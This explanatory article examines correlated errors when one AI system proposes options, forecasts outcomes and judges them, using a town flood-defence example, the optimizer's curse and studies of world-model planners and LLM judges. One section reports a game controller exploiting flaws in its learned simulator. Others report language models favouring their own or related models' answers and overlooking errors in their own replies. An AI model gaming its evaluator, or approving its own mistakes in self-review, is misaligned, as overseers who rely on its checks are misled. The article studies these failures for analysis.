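# Correlated failure when one AI system proposes options, forecasts their outcomes and judges between them

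## What does it mean for one system to propose, forecast and judge?

An AI system that helps with a decision can do three jobs. As a proposer, it suggests options. As a forecaster, it predicts what each option would lead to. As a judge, it uses those forecasts to compare the options, and ranks them or picks one. People, committees and ordinary computer programs can do these jobs too. A large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives, can do all three at once. When someone asks a chatbot what to do about a problem, the same model often suggests a few options, describes where each would lead and makes a recommendation. A model that does all three jobs is an undivided system.

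Having one system propose options, forecast their outcomes and judge between them is convenient and often works well, but it risks correlated failure. Engineers use this term for safeguards that fail together because they share a cause, as when a flood disables two backup generators in the same basement. In a system that does all three jobs, one mistaken belief can shape the options, the forecasts and the judgment. Because the three are then consistent with each other, nothing in the answer looks wrong. This risk is one motive for designs that separate the jobs, such as K. Eric Drexler's open agency model. Whether the benefits of separation outweigh the drawbacks depends on how often the steps fail together and how much separating them would change that.

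### The error that belongs to each job

A proposer can fail to come up with a good option. A forecaster can get an option's consequences wrong, such as its cost, timing or side effects. A judge can have accurate forecasts and still weigh them badly, for example by counting what a scheme costs to build and ignoring how often it fails.

Later stages can make up for some of this. An accurate forecast exposes a bad proposal, and a judge who knows the field may question a forecast that looks too good. But no forecaster or judge can choose an option that was never proposed, so the result cannot be better than the best option on the list, however good the forecasts and judgment are.

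Some designs reduce this problem by letting the judge propose actions too. For the final choice, *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) gives the model candidate actions with their forecasts and instructs it to write a new action if every candidate is insufficient. However, that action has no forecast. The judge also writes a new action only if it rates every candidate as insufficient, and a judge that shares the proposer's error will tend to rate poor candidates as good.

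### A town and its pumps

Suppose the council of a town on a flood-prone river asks an AI adviser to choose a flood defence for the next thirty years. Whatever task it is given, the adviser underestimates how much maintenance pumps need. It puts the upkeep of a pump scheme at 50,000 a year, when the true figure is 300,000, and pumps that don't get that upkeep are likely to fail during a flood.

The belief first affects the list of options. Four of the adviser's five schemes rely on pumps, and the fifth is an embankment. Letting floodwater onto farmland upstream would protect the town for 13 million in total, but the adviser leaves this scheme out because cheap pumps make it seem like a lot of trouble for no benefit.

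The adviser then forecasts that the best pump scheme will run reliably for thirty years and cost 11.5 million in total, with 10 million for installation and 1.5 million for upkeep. The embankment costs 14 million to build and 100,000 a year to maintain, or 17 million over the same period. The adviser therefore chooses the pumps, which appear 5.5 million cheaper. With the correct upkeep figure, the pumps would have cost 19 million, 2 million more than the embankment.

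The council receives a list full of pumps, a table in which pumps do well and a recommendation for pumps, which all seem to support one another. A judge who had once run a waterworks would have questioned the upkeep figure of 50,000, but the adviser sees nothing odd in it when it judges the options. If a suspicious councillor asks the adviser to check again, its answer will rest on the same belief that shaped the list, the table and the recommendation.

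A better forecaster would only partly help. It would correct the forecast from 11.5 million to 19 million, and the town would choose the embankment instead. But the embankment still costs 4 million more than the upstream scheme, which the system never proposed.

### How much agreement is worth

Error correlation measures how much more often two parties err on the same cases than chance would predict. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. Agreement between the two parties is evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent.

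Suppose two checks look for a flaw in a plan. One misses it with probability p, the other with probability q. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability pq. With error correlation r, the general formula is

P(both miss) = pq + r · √( p(1−p) · q(1−q) )

This is the definition of correlation, rearranged. If each check scores 1 when it misses the flaw and 0 when it catches it, the scores have means p and q and standard deviations √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Their covariance is the probability that both checks miss, minus pq, and r is that covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations.

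If each check misses one flaw in five, then p = q = 0.2, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. For the last column of the table, we also assume that half of all plans have a flaw and that both checks always pass a sound plan.

| Error correlation r | Both checks miss the flaw | Second check misses, given that the first did | Flawed plans among those that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
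| 0 | 4% | 20% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 16.7% |

A single check would reduce the share of flawed plans from 50% to 16.7%. At r = 1, the second check does not reduce it further, though the council still sees two approvals, as in every other row.

The value of r can reach 1 only if the two checks miss flaws equally often. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, at most 10% of flaws can get past both checks, which caps r at about 0.67. More important for the town, r is an average over many cases, so a low value can hide a shared blind spot, where one party makes a certain kind of error and the other regularly fails to notice it. An adviser could have a modest error correlation across all the plans a town might consider and still go wrong at every stage whenever a plan involves pumps.

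### Why the errors might go together

At least three causes can produce the same harmonious report, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest cause of correlated failure is shared ignorance. The adviser does not know what pumps cost to maintain, so it cannot catch a mistake about that cost in any plan, whether its own or someone else's. Showing it the same plan under another name does not help. The missing knowledge has to come from a party that learned different things or from outside evidence, meaning a check that does not depend on a model's opinion, such as a neighbouring town's maintenance records.

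Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others, is a different problem. Here the model can spot the error, and would do so in a rival consultant's plan, but it judges its own plan more leniently. If this is the problem, it may be enough to hide who wrote the plan or to have the same model judge it in a new session.

Any judge that scores many options will overrate some and underrate others, and picking the top score favours the ones it overrates. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, doesn't require the judge to favour an option or to be ignorant of the whole subject. Even if an adviser's estimates were right on average, the scheme it ranked first would tend to turn out worse for the council than it had estimated. A fresh estimate of that scheme, from someone whose errors differ, would reveal some of the overestimate.

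All three could be at work in the flood case, and the council could not tell which from the report alone. It could learn more by giving the adviser the same pump scheme under an engineering firm's letterhead. If the adviser now objects to the upkeep figure, it had the knowledge all along and favour was part of the problem. If it approves the scheme again, ignorance is the better guess.

### Who does which job in current agents

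Software agents, programs that carry out a task step by step, often do all three jobs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a common pattern called "propose–simulate–score". The agent lists candidate actions, a world model (a component that predicts what an action would do to its surroundings) works out the immediate result of each, and a scoring rule selects the best. The components that fill these roles vary between agents. In WebDreamer, an agent for using websites, a language model generates, simulates and scores the candidates, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

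*SPIRAL* (Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning agent that is a clear case of an undivided system. The agent plans sequences of calls to software tools, such as those for booking meetings or making bank transfers. One language model fills three roles, each with its own prompt. As Planner, it writes the next tool call. As Simulator, it invents a one-line result for that call. As Critic, it scores the plan so far from 0 to 1 for its likelihood of success. A search procedure repeats this up to fifty times, growing a tree of partial plans and concentrating on the branches with the best scores.

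The model's opinion does not settle the score alone. Half of it comes from the Critic and half from a heuristic for whether the action is valid, and the search did significantly worse with either half alone. Still, the route for a shared error is easy to trace. The Simulator's prompt asks for a plausible result that fits the user's goal, and both of its sample results come from calls that worked. In the paper's pseudocode the Critic then reads the plan with the invented result already in it, so a false forecast arrives looking like an observation. (The main text describes a Critic that works alongside the Simulator and rates the action itself.)

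Giving one model all three roles can still improve accuracy a great deal, even though the roles share a source. With Llama 4 Maverick, Zhang and colleagues report 83% accuracy on a set of everyday tool-use tasks, against 61% for the best variant of ordinary step-by-step prompting. With Llama 3.3, removing the Simulator cut accuracy on a second set of tasks from 97% to 69%. These figures count solved tasks, however, and do not measure how often the three roles went wrong together on the rest.

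One game-playing agent writes down the belief that its forecasts and judgments share. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes a language model that learns games without instructions and keeps a rulebook in plain English. The agent uses this rulebook both to predict what a move will do and to assess how promising a position is, so a wrong rule affects both. In Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, the rulebook describes a hole in one place as a wall that the player merely bumps into, and in another as instant defeat. The agent can correct such errors because it revises the rulebook every five games, using the results of play as outside evidence. When Wang and colleagues let it write the rules for Minesweeper only once, its success rate rose briefly, stalled and then declined. The town cannot correct errors through repeated play in this way, because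 it has no practice floods.

Other agents use a separate world model to simulate outcomes. *How To Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that stays fixed throughout to list five candidate actions in order of preference. A world model predicts what the agent would observe after each action. The fixed model then rates each predicted observation from 1 to 10, and the agent carries out the action with the top rating. The same model therefore proposes and judges, while a separate one forecasts. The better forecasters use recorded experience of the environment, either by training further on it or by looking up similar past cases.

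The agent's performance depended heavily on the forecaster. Ashok and colleagues scaled rewards so that 1 is what the agent earns with perfect forecasts. In a simulated online shop, their largest fixed model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.90 with no forecasts. Its score fell to 0.60 with forecasts from a language model relying only on general knowledge, and reached 0.94 when the forecaster had trained on recorded experience. Across five environments, the forecasts from general knowledge lowered this model's score in four and did not change it in the fifth. The three other models gained from such forecasts in 13 of 15 cases, mostly from a lower starting score. These results are evidence of the harm a poor forecaster can do, but they are weaker evidence about shared error, because the experiment did not test whether the judge would have made the same mistakes as the forecaster.

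The forecaster in this design is also not wholly independent of the proposer. The recorded experience comes from the same fixed model acting in the environment, so the forecaster has no record of actions that the model never tries. Ashok and colleagues found that recordings made only by pursuing the task or only by exploring gave poor world models, and that a mixture worked best. Similarly, an adviser that had only recorded the performance of pumps would have no record to learn from if someone suggested flooding the farmland.

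Using a separate model as the forecaster does not guarantee better results either. *World Reasoning Arena* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) paired one planner, which proposes and selects actions for a robot, with several separate world models. With the best of them, the planner succeeded in four more of 15 household scenarios than it did alone, and with another it succeeded in one fewer. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested sharing more directly by letting a planner simulate results on 24 tool-use tasks with either its own underlying model or a different one. The planner's own model had a slightly higher overall score under one search method (44.8% against 42.8%), but the different model scored higher under another (42.4% against 37.5%). Ganapavarapu and Patel found neither arrangement conclusively better.

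## Why is the option that scores best often overrated?

The option with the highest estimate is often overrated because choosing it favours overestimates, even when the forecaster's estimates of each option are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and analysed it for decision analysts, who rank alternatives by estimated value and recommend the top one.

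The pump error in the flood example is separate from the optimizer's curse. A council with enough maintenance records could correct every pump forecast by the same amount, but the optimizer's curse would remain.

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in three lines. Let μ stand for an option's true value and V for its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate w (for winner) and the option that is truly best b. Then

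V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because no option's true value is above μ(b), and the second because no option's estimate is above V(w). The estimates do not affect which option is truly best, so V(b) − μ(b) averages zero. The winner's overestimate, on the left, therefore averages zero or more.

### Ten plans of equal value

Suppose the council has ten flood plans, each worth 100 million over thirty years in avoided damage minus costs. A new adviser, with no blind spot about pumps, estimates the value of each plan. Its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 million.

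On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be 115.4 million, so the council will expect 15.4 million more than it gets. The highest estimate will be below 100 million only if all ten errors are negative, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

The figure of 15.4 is the standard deviation times 1.54, which is the average value of the highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. The pages of Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces give multipliers of 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. The multiplier keeps growing, but more and more slowly, reaching about 2.5 for a hundred options and 3.2 for a thousand. Under the same assumptions, a chatbot that lists five plans would therefore overrate its favourite by 11.6 million.

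Since all ten plans are equally good, the council loses nothing by choosing this one over the other nine. But relying on the 115.4 million figure is harmful if it leads the council to turn down an eleventh plan reliably valued at 110 million.

The overestimate is largest when the plans' true values are equal. If one plan is far better than the rest, the judge will usually pick it because it is better, and its estimate will be right on average. But the overestimate shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought as the gaps between plans grow. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced a set of figures after a reader found an error in the original simulation. With three plans worth 90, 100 and 110 million and the same errors as before, the adviser picks the best plan 73% of the time, and the corrected overestimate is 5.4 million, compared with 2.2 million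 in the original paper. With plans worth 80, 100 and 120 million, the overestimate is still 2.1 million.

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy and combining it with what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose flood plans of this kind are usually worth about 100 million, with a standard deviation of 10 million, and the adviser's errors have the same standard deviation. The prior expectation and the forecast then get equal weight, so a forecast of 115.4 million becomes 107.7 million. Choosing by these adjusted values removes the curse if the prior expectation is sound. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities should come from. A council could get them from records of the predicted and actual benefits of earlier schemes. If the same AI system supplies both the probabilities and the forecast, the correction depends on the same beliefs as the forecast.

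### What a second forecaster adds

Instead of relying on the original adviser, forecaster A, the council could ask a second forecaster, B, to value the winning plan. Both forecasters' errors have a standard deviation of 10 million, and their errors on the same plan have correlation r. Errors on different plans remain independent.

If the errors are jointly normal, B's error on a plan splits into a part that follows A's error and a part that has nothing to do with it:

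error of B = r · (error of A) + √(1 − r²) · U

Here U is independent of all A's errors, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 million. The council picked the winner using only A's estimates, so U still averages zero for the winning plan. A's error on that plan averages 15.4 million, so B's error averages r × 15.4 million, and the gap the council sees between the two forecasts averages (1 − r) × 15.4 million.

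| Error correlation r | A overrates the winner by | B overrates the winner by | Visible gap between A and B | How often B's forecast is no lower than A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 0 | 15.4 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 15.4 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 17% |
| 1 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 0 | 100% |

Correlation leaves error in the second forecast and also shrinks the gap between the two forecasts, which the council could have used to detect the error. At r = 1, both forecasts are 115.4 million, so the council has no reason to doubt either. In the middle row, B's forecast is 9.2 million lower, and the council may think this difference is the whole error, but B's forecast is still 6.2 million too high.

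The last column shows that even a fully independent forecaster fails to give a lower forecast one time in eleven, because its own error on that plan may happen to be large and positive. The gap is therefore a reliable signal only over many decisions.

The plans need not be equal in value. If they differ, A's average overestimate shrinks, but B's is still r times as large. If B's errors are twice as spread out as A's, however, B's overestimate doubles. People are most likely to break the assumption that B has no part in the choice. Suppose the council averages the two forecasts for every plan and then picks the plan with the highest average. The average forecast now overrates the winner by 15.4 × √((1 + r)/2), which is 10.9 million even when r = 0, and nobody is left to give a fresh estimate. Averaging first helps the council choose better when the plans differ in value, so the council has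 to trade off a better choice against an unbiased estimate of what the chosen plan is worth.

### Errors that all the options share

The correlation r is between two forecasters' errors on the same plan. One forecaster's errors on different plans can also be correlated, but this affects the ranking differently. If the adviser overestimates the damage that a flood would do, it may overvalue every plan by 20 million. The same plan still scores highest, because every score has risen by the same amount.

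Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share elements in this way. In their example, every scheme for developing an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil is there. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the judge picks it. If the errors always match, the winner's estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so the average overestimate is zero. For the ten flood plans, if half the variance of the errors comes from a shared source, only the other half can affect the choice, and the average overestimate falls from 15.4 million to 10.9 million.

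An error that affects every plan equally still does harm when the council compares the plans with something outside the list. Overestimating the value of each plan by 20 million can make all ten look better than building nothing. The original adviser's pump error was worse in another respect, because an error that affects only part of the list changes the ranking, and this one overstated the value of four of the five schemes but not the embankment.

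### Picking with one estimate and valuing with another

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, ran into the optimizer's curse in a form that compounds. Q-learning, one of its standard methods, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the program takes that action and acts well from then on. After each action the program receives a reward R, arrives in a new situation s′, and moves the entry towards

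R + γ · (the highest entry for s′)

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The same noisy table picks the best next action and supplies its value, so each update tends to be too high. The excess then passes to the entries for earlier situations, whose updates draw on this one.

Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), proposed keeping two tables, A and B, and never letting one of them do both jobs in the same update:

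1. The program chooses an action using both tables, for example by averaging them, and observes R and s′.
2. It chooses at random which table to update. Suppose it is A.
3. It finds the action with the highest entry in table A for s′.
4. It looks up the value of that action in table B.
5. It moves A's entry for the original action towards R + γ times the value from B, and leaves B alone.

When the draw goes the other way, A and B swap roles. Each experience updates only one table, and van Hasselt stresses that the two must learn from separate experience. In the flood example, table B is a second forecaster with r close to 0, though probably not exactly 0, since each table learns partly from the other's values. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, a 2021 paper on the method's remaining errors, compares the second table to cross-validation, which tests an estimate on data not used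 to make it.

Roulette is a useful test because the right answer is known. Van Hasselt offered the program 170 bets, nearly all of which lose about five cents per dollar on average, and the option of leaving the table with no gain or loss. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning estimated the value of every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule for the size of the updates lowered the estimates to about $9.60, which is still far too high for a losing bet. Double Q-learning converged much faster and showed no significant underestimation in this game.

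Double Q-learning can underestimate the value of the best action. If table A picks a different action, table B's estimate for that action is right on average, and so on average lower than the value of the best one. Van Hasselt proved that the result is never too high on average when the two sets of estimates are independent and unbiased. The underestimate is a problem for Q-learning because the update is meant to use the value of the best action. It would matter less to a council, which wants to know what its chosen plan is worth, because B's estimate of that is right on average.

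Having more options can also increase the overestimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives an example where every action has the same true value. Q-learning's overestimate grew with the number of actions, while Double Q-learning stayed unbiased.

### An agent that exploited its own simulator

The errors in these examples are random, but a learned simulator's errors follow a pattern that an agent training inside it can find. The best-known early case is Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a version of the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs. They used the recordings to train a world model to predict what the player would see next and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller, entirely inside this simulated game, to survive as long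 as possible.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting at all, and others that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the world model's internal state, which made that model's flaws easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber varied how random the simulator's predictions were, trained a controller at each setting, and tested each controller in 100 plays of the real game. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Random play scores 210.

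| Randomness of the simulator | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller that scored almost perfectly in Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator did slightly worse than random play in the real game. This was only partly because it exploited the simulator's flaws. With the simulator's randomness at its lowest setting, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn. More randomness made the flaws harder to exploit, and the best real score came from training in a simulator that was harder than the game itself. Too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the right setting only by testing in the real game, which gave them evidence from outside the simulator.

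Training adapted this controller's whole behaviour to the simulator, and training a system against its own judge raises the same worry. But planners that only search a list of actions can run into the same flaws.

### Missing candidates and misranked ones

When such a planner fails, either it never considered a good plan or it scored a bad one too highly. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these search failures and scoring failures, and introduces a way to tell them apart.

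The planners in this study receive a picture of the goal. A search procedure (the proposer) suggests sequences of actions, a world model (the forecaster) predicts the outcome of each, and a distance rule (the judge) scores each predicted outcome by its distance from the goal picture, where smaller is better. In the standard set-up, the search tries 300 sequences, keeps the ten best, samples 300 more around them, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds.

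The test needs a task with a known solution. Jia and colleagues took segments of recorded demonstrations and used the final frame of each as the goal, so the recorded actions were sure to reach it. After each failure, they scored those actions with the planner's own rule. If the recorded actions scored better than every candidate the planner had tried, the search was at fault, because the planner would have chosen them had it considered them. If some candidate scored as well or better, the fault was in the scoring.

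On PushT, a task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block to a target, the planner failed 20 of 64 development tasks. In 17 of those, the known solution beat all 900 candidates that Jia and colleagues had recorded. When they ran these candidates in the simulator, they found that a perfect judge choosing among them could have solved only three of the failed tasks, the same three that the test had labelled as scoring failures.

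Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, gave the opposite result. With DINO-WM, one of two world models in the comparison, the planner failed 67 of 112 tasks, and the known solution never beat all the candidates. To find out whether the distance rule or the predictions were at fault, Jia and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen success scores better than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rule got 0.94 on the outcomes the plans actually reached but only 0.54 on the predicted outcomes, so the fault lay with the forecaster (the world model) rather than the judge (the distance rule). The world model predicted that the known solution would end at a distance of 0.58 from the goal, when the true distance was 0, and that the planner's own choices would end at 0.32.

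The same test can be run on the town's adviser. Suppose the council gives it the missing upstream scheme, and it correctly forecasts a cost of 13 million. It still forecasts 11.5 million for the best pump scheme, so it recommends pumps even with the longer list. Once someone corrects the pump forecast to 19 million, the upstream scheme becomes the best option, but the adviser can recommend it only if it is on the list.

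Jia and colleagues expected the two kinds of failure to need different remedies, and tried several. They made the search four times larger. They also retrieved recorded demonstrations with start and end positions similar to those of the task. A "warm start" includes these demonstrations among the first candidates and lets the planner refine them. Averaging takes the mean of the 30 closest demonstrations and carries it out without using the world model. The results with DINO-WM were as follows.

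| | PushT | Metaworld |
|---|---|---|
| Search failures among all failures | 29 of 34 | 0 of 67 |
| Tasks solved, standard search | 62 of 96 | 45 of 112 |
| Tasks solved, search four times larger | 70 of 96 | 43 of 112 |
| Tasks solved, warm start | 80 of 96 | 100 of 168 |
| Tasks solved, averaging | 44 of 96 | 127 of 168 |

The last two Metaworld figures come from a new and larger set of tasks. The planner did best with better candidates and its own judgment when forecasts were good, but without the world model's judgment when they were bad. The fairest comparison gives every method the same 30 demonstrations for each of the 168 Metaworld tasks. Averaging the candidates solved 127 tasks, while letting the world model choose one candidate solved 84 with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM.

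That result is less general than it looks. The retrieval step used the target position of the robot's hand, and without that position averaging solved only 13 of the 168 tasks. Most of averaging's lead over the warm start came from putting the hand in the right place. When only the object had to reach its goal, that lead could have been due to chance, although averaging still clearly beat the world model's choice. Averaging also fails when the path must be precise. On Wall, a task in which an agent has to get through a door, it solved 3 of 64, because the agent went through the door at different times in different demonstrations.

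In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran the planner's final candidates for the same two world models and counted how many worked. With JEPA-WM and a small search on PointMaze, where a ball has to roll through a maze, at least one candidate succeeded in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scored candidate succeeded in only 56.2%. A candidate drawn at random succeeded in 34.0%. The planner therefore often passed over a plan that would have worked. On PushT, only 26.4% of episodes had any successful candidate, which fits Jia and colleagues' finding that search is the weak point there.

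Zhang and Li also applied the distance rule to real outcomes instead of forecasts. On PointMaze this removed nearly all of the ranking error, so the error came mostly from the forecasts, as on Metaworld in the other study. On PushT it removed very little, because the distance rule itself was poor at separating the final candidates. A bad score can therefore come from the forecaster or the judge, and replacing one does not fix the other. The two studies' Metaworld results are harder to compare, because in Zhang and Li's version none of the planner's candidates could finish the task within the time it planned for.

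### When more search helps

More search finds better options and also gives the judge more errors to choose from. A small extension of the flood example shows the balance. Let the plans' true values vary around 100 million with standard deviation s, and let the adviser's errors have standard deviation e. If m is the multiplier for the number of plans (1.54 for ten, 3.24 for a thousand), then on average

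winner's true value above 100 = m · s² / √(s² + e²)

winner's overestimate = m · e² / √(s² + e²)

With e fixed at 10 million, this gives:

| Spread of true values (s) | Number of plans | True value above 100 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.6 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 31.8 |

Choosing from a thousand plans instead of ten gains the town 12 million if the plans differ as much as the forecast errors do. If the plans are nearly alike, the larger choice gains the town 0.7 million, while the forecast for the winning plan rises by more than 17 million.

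In this simple model, more search never makes the outcome worse. It can do so only if the errors are larger for some options than for others. Learned forecasters have such errors because they predict well near their training data and badly far from it, and a wider search reaches more of the strange options that they overrate. Jia and colleagues saw signs of this problem on Metaworld. The larger search found plans with better predicted scores in 108 of 112 tasks, but real outcomes did not improve correspondingly. With JEPA-WM, the number of solved tasks rose from 27 to 34, which may be due to chance.

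The world model also chose from more and more of the same 30 demonstrations. Choosing from many instead of few raised success from 47% to 63% where the model ranked a task's demonstrations most accurately, but lowered it from 42% to 32% where it ranked them least accurately.

Which of these happens seems to depend more on the forecaster's accuracy than on the task. Jia and colleagues kept PushT unchanged and degraded only the world model, by storing its numbers less precisely. With DINO-WM, scoring failures rose from 22% of all failures at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 91% at 4 bits. The warm start, which relies on the world model, solved 86 of 96 episodes at full precision, 57 at 6 bits and 6 at 4 bits. Averaging, which does not use the model, solved 53 at every precision. This is the strongest evidence in the study because nothing else changed. Still, comparing the methods' success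 rates would have led to the same choices as the diagnosis.

On PushT, Zhang and Li found that a single plan succeeded in 12.5% of episodes after a small search and 67.4% after a large one. After the large search, the top-scored candidate and a random one from the final round each succeeded in 66.7% of episodes. The score was still useful, because it had already steered 30 rounds of search towards promising plans, but the remaining candidates were so alike that there was little left to distinguish. Zhang and Li also trained two new scoring rules that ranked fixed sets of candidates better, but neither raised the success rate.

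On PointMaze, carrying out the first part of a plan, looking at the result and planning again helped even after a large search. This raised success from 77.1% to 91.0% with the same forecaster and judge, because each new observation corrected the forecast. The town could do something similar by installing one pump and recording its upkeep for a few years before it pays for the rest.

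## Do language models miss or excuse their own mistakes?

The optimizer's curse affects even an impartial judge with no gaps in its knowledge. A language model that reviews its own work may also let a mistake through because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because it judges its own work more leniently.

Researchers separate these two causes by keeping the text the same and changing only whether it appears to come from the model. The town council could run a similar test with the engineering firm's letterhead.

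In another kind of experiment, researchers give a judge model wrong answers from several models, including its own, without saying which model wrote each one. This shows whether the judge accepts its own errors more often than other models', but it doesn't show why.

### Preferring one's own answers

Early studies found that models rated their own summaries and chat replies above other text that people considered equally good. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer such text because they wrote it. They found that self-preference rose linearly with a model's ability to recognize its own text. They also changed this ability directly by fine-tuning the models (training them further on a narrow task), which made self-recognition almost perfect. As a control, they fine-tuned models on other properties that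 might have explained the link.

A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that beats a weak rival every time is right to choose itself every time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with known correct answers to separate justified preference from bias. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and much of this preference was justified. The harmful part, choosing their own wrong answers, persisted mainly on questions that the judging model answered badly, which are also the questions where a user most needs the review.

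Even the harmful part of self-preference may not be favouritism. A judge that doesn't know the right answer will often pick a wrong one, whoever wrote it. Since a model's own wrong answers come from questions it finds hard, its uncertainty on those questions can look like self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference, on average, to this uncertainty, and about half of the results it re-examined lost statistical significance. This is strong evidence against treating every vote a model casts for its own answer as favouritism. It is less reassuring about safety, because a judge can still approve its own errors out of ignorance.

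### Favour for a relative's answers

For the many questions that have no provably correct answer, researchers can still control for quality by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models (a family is a set of related models from one developer). Judges from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders. No judge scored its own text, so any favouritism within a family was towards a related model's answers.

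A better way to test whether a judge favors its own model family is to compare the support that family gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three. Support is the share of comparisons won, with a tie, or a verdict that changed with the order of the answers, counting as half. Simply measuring how much a judge prefers its own family's answers to the rest confuses bias with answer quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked heavily biased, at 16 percentage points, and the Yi judge looked fair, at −0.4, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest.

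| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The Yi judge had seemed fair because it raised weak answers to an average score. Its lift was as large as Qwen's.

Awuni and colleagues also had two people judge some of the pairs without knowing who wrote each answer. On that subset, adjusting for the human verdicts barely changed the same-family effect (the coefficient was 0.370 before and 0.382 after). The two raters agreed on only about two thirds of the items, so they could have missed small differences in quality. The measured lift may also be too small, because more than half of the models' verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, and counting those as half removes any favouritism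 in them.

A judge might favour text from its own model family because that text is easier for it to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, a word or piece of a word. On average, the judges assigned about twice as much probability to tokens in their own family's answers as to tokens in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this probability to a statistical model that already controlled for quality, style and length, the same-family effect shrank by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

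The 61% is a statistical association, and Awuni and colleagues do not claim that likelihood causes that share of the favour. Something else could make related text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. But if familiarity plays a part, hiding the author's name won't remove its effect, because a natural-looking figure such as 50,000 for pump upkeep will be just as familiar to the adviser in anyone's report.

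### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested directly whether models overlook errors that they know how to correct. The test has three steps:

1. Take a question and a wrong answer to it.
2. Put the wrong answer in the user's message, and let the model reply.
3. Put the same wrong answer at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue.

In Tsui's illustration, a model corrects the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appears in the user's message, but when the same claim appears in the model's own reply, the model ends the reply without correcting it.

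The "self-correction blind spot" compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means it makes no difference where the error appears, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average across 14 open models not specially trained to reason was 64.5%, so for every 100 errors such a model recovers from in a user's message, it would recover from only about 35 in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, answered 99.7% of the easiest questions correctly when the error was in the user's message, and 42.7% when it was in its own reply.

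The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui planted, so it is not the share of a model's own mistakes that survive a self-check. Tsui planted errors so that he could use ones the model provably knows how to correct. A model's natural errors don't allow the same comparison, because the model has by definition already failed to correct them. Tsui therefore put the natural errors in a user's message, where the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models had the knowledge to catch at least that share. They may have missed the rest through ignorance, or for some other reason that the change of position did not fix.

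The test also measures only whether a model corrects itself unprompted, which is narrower than judging. Nobody asks the model to check its reply. Moving the error changes both its apparent author and its place in the conversation, so Tsui limits the claim to the error's role in the conversation, not its authorship.

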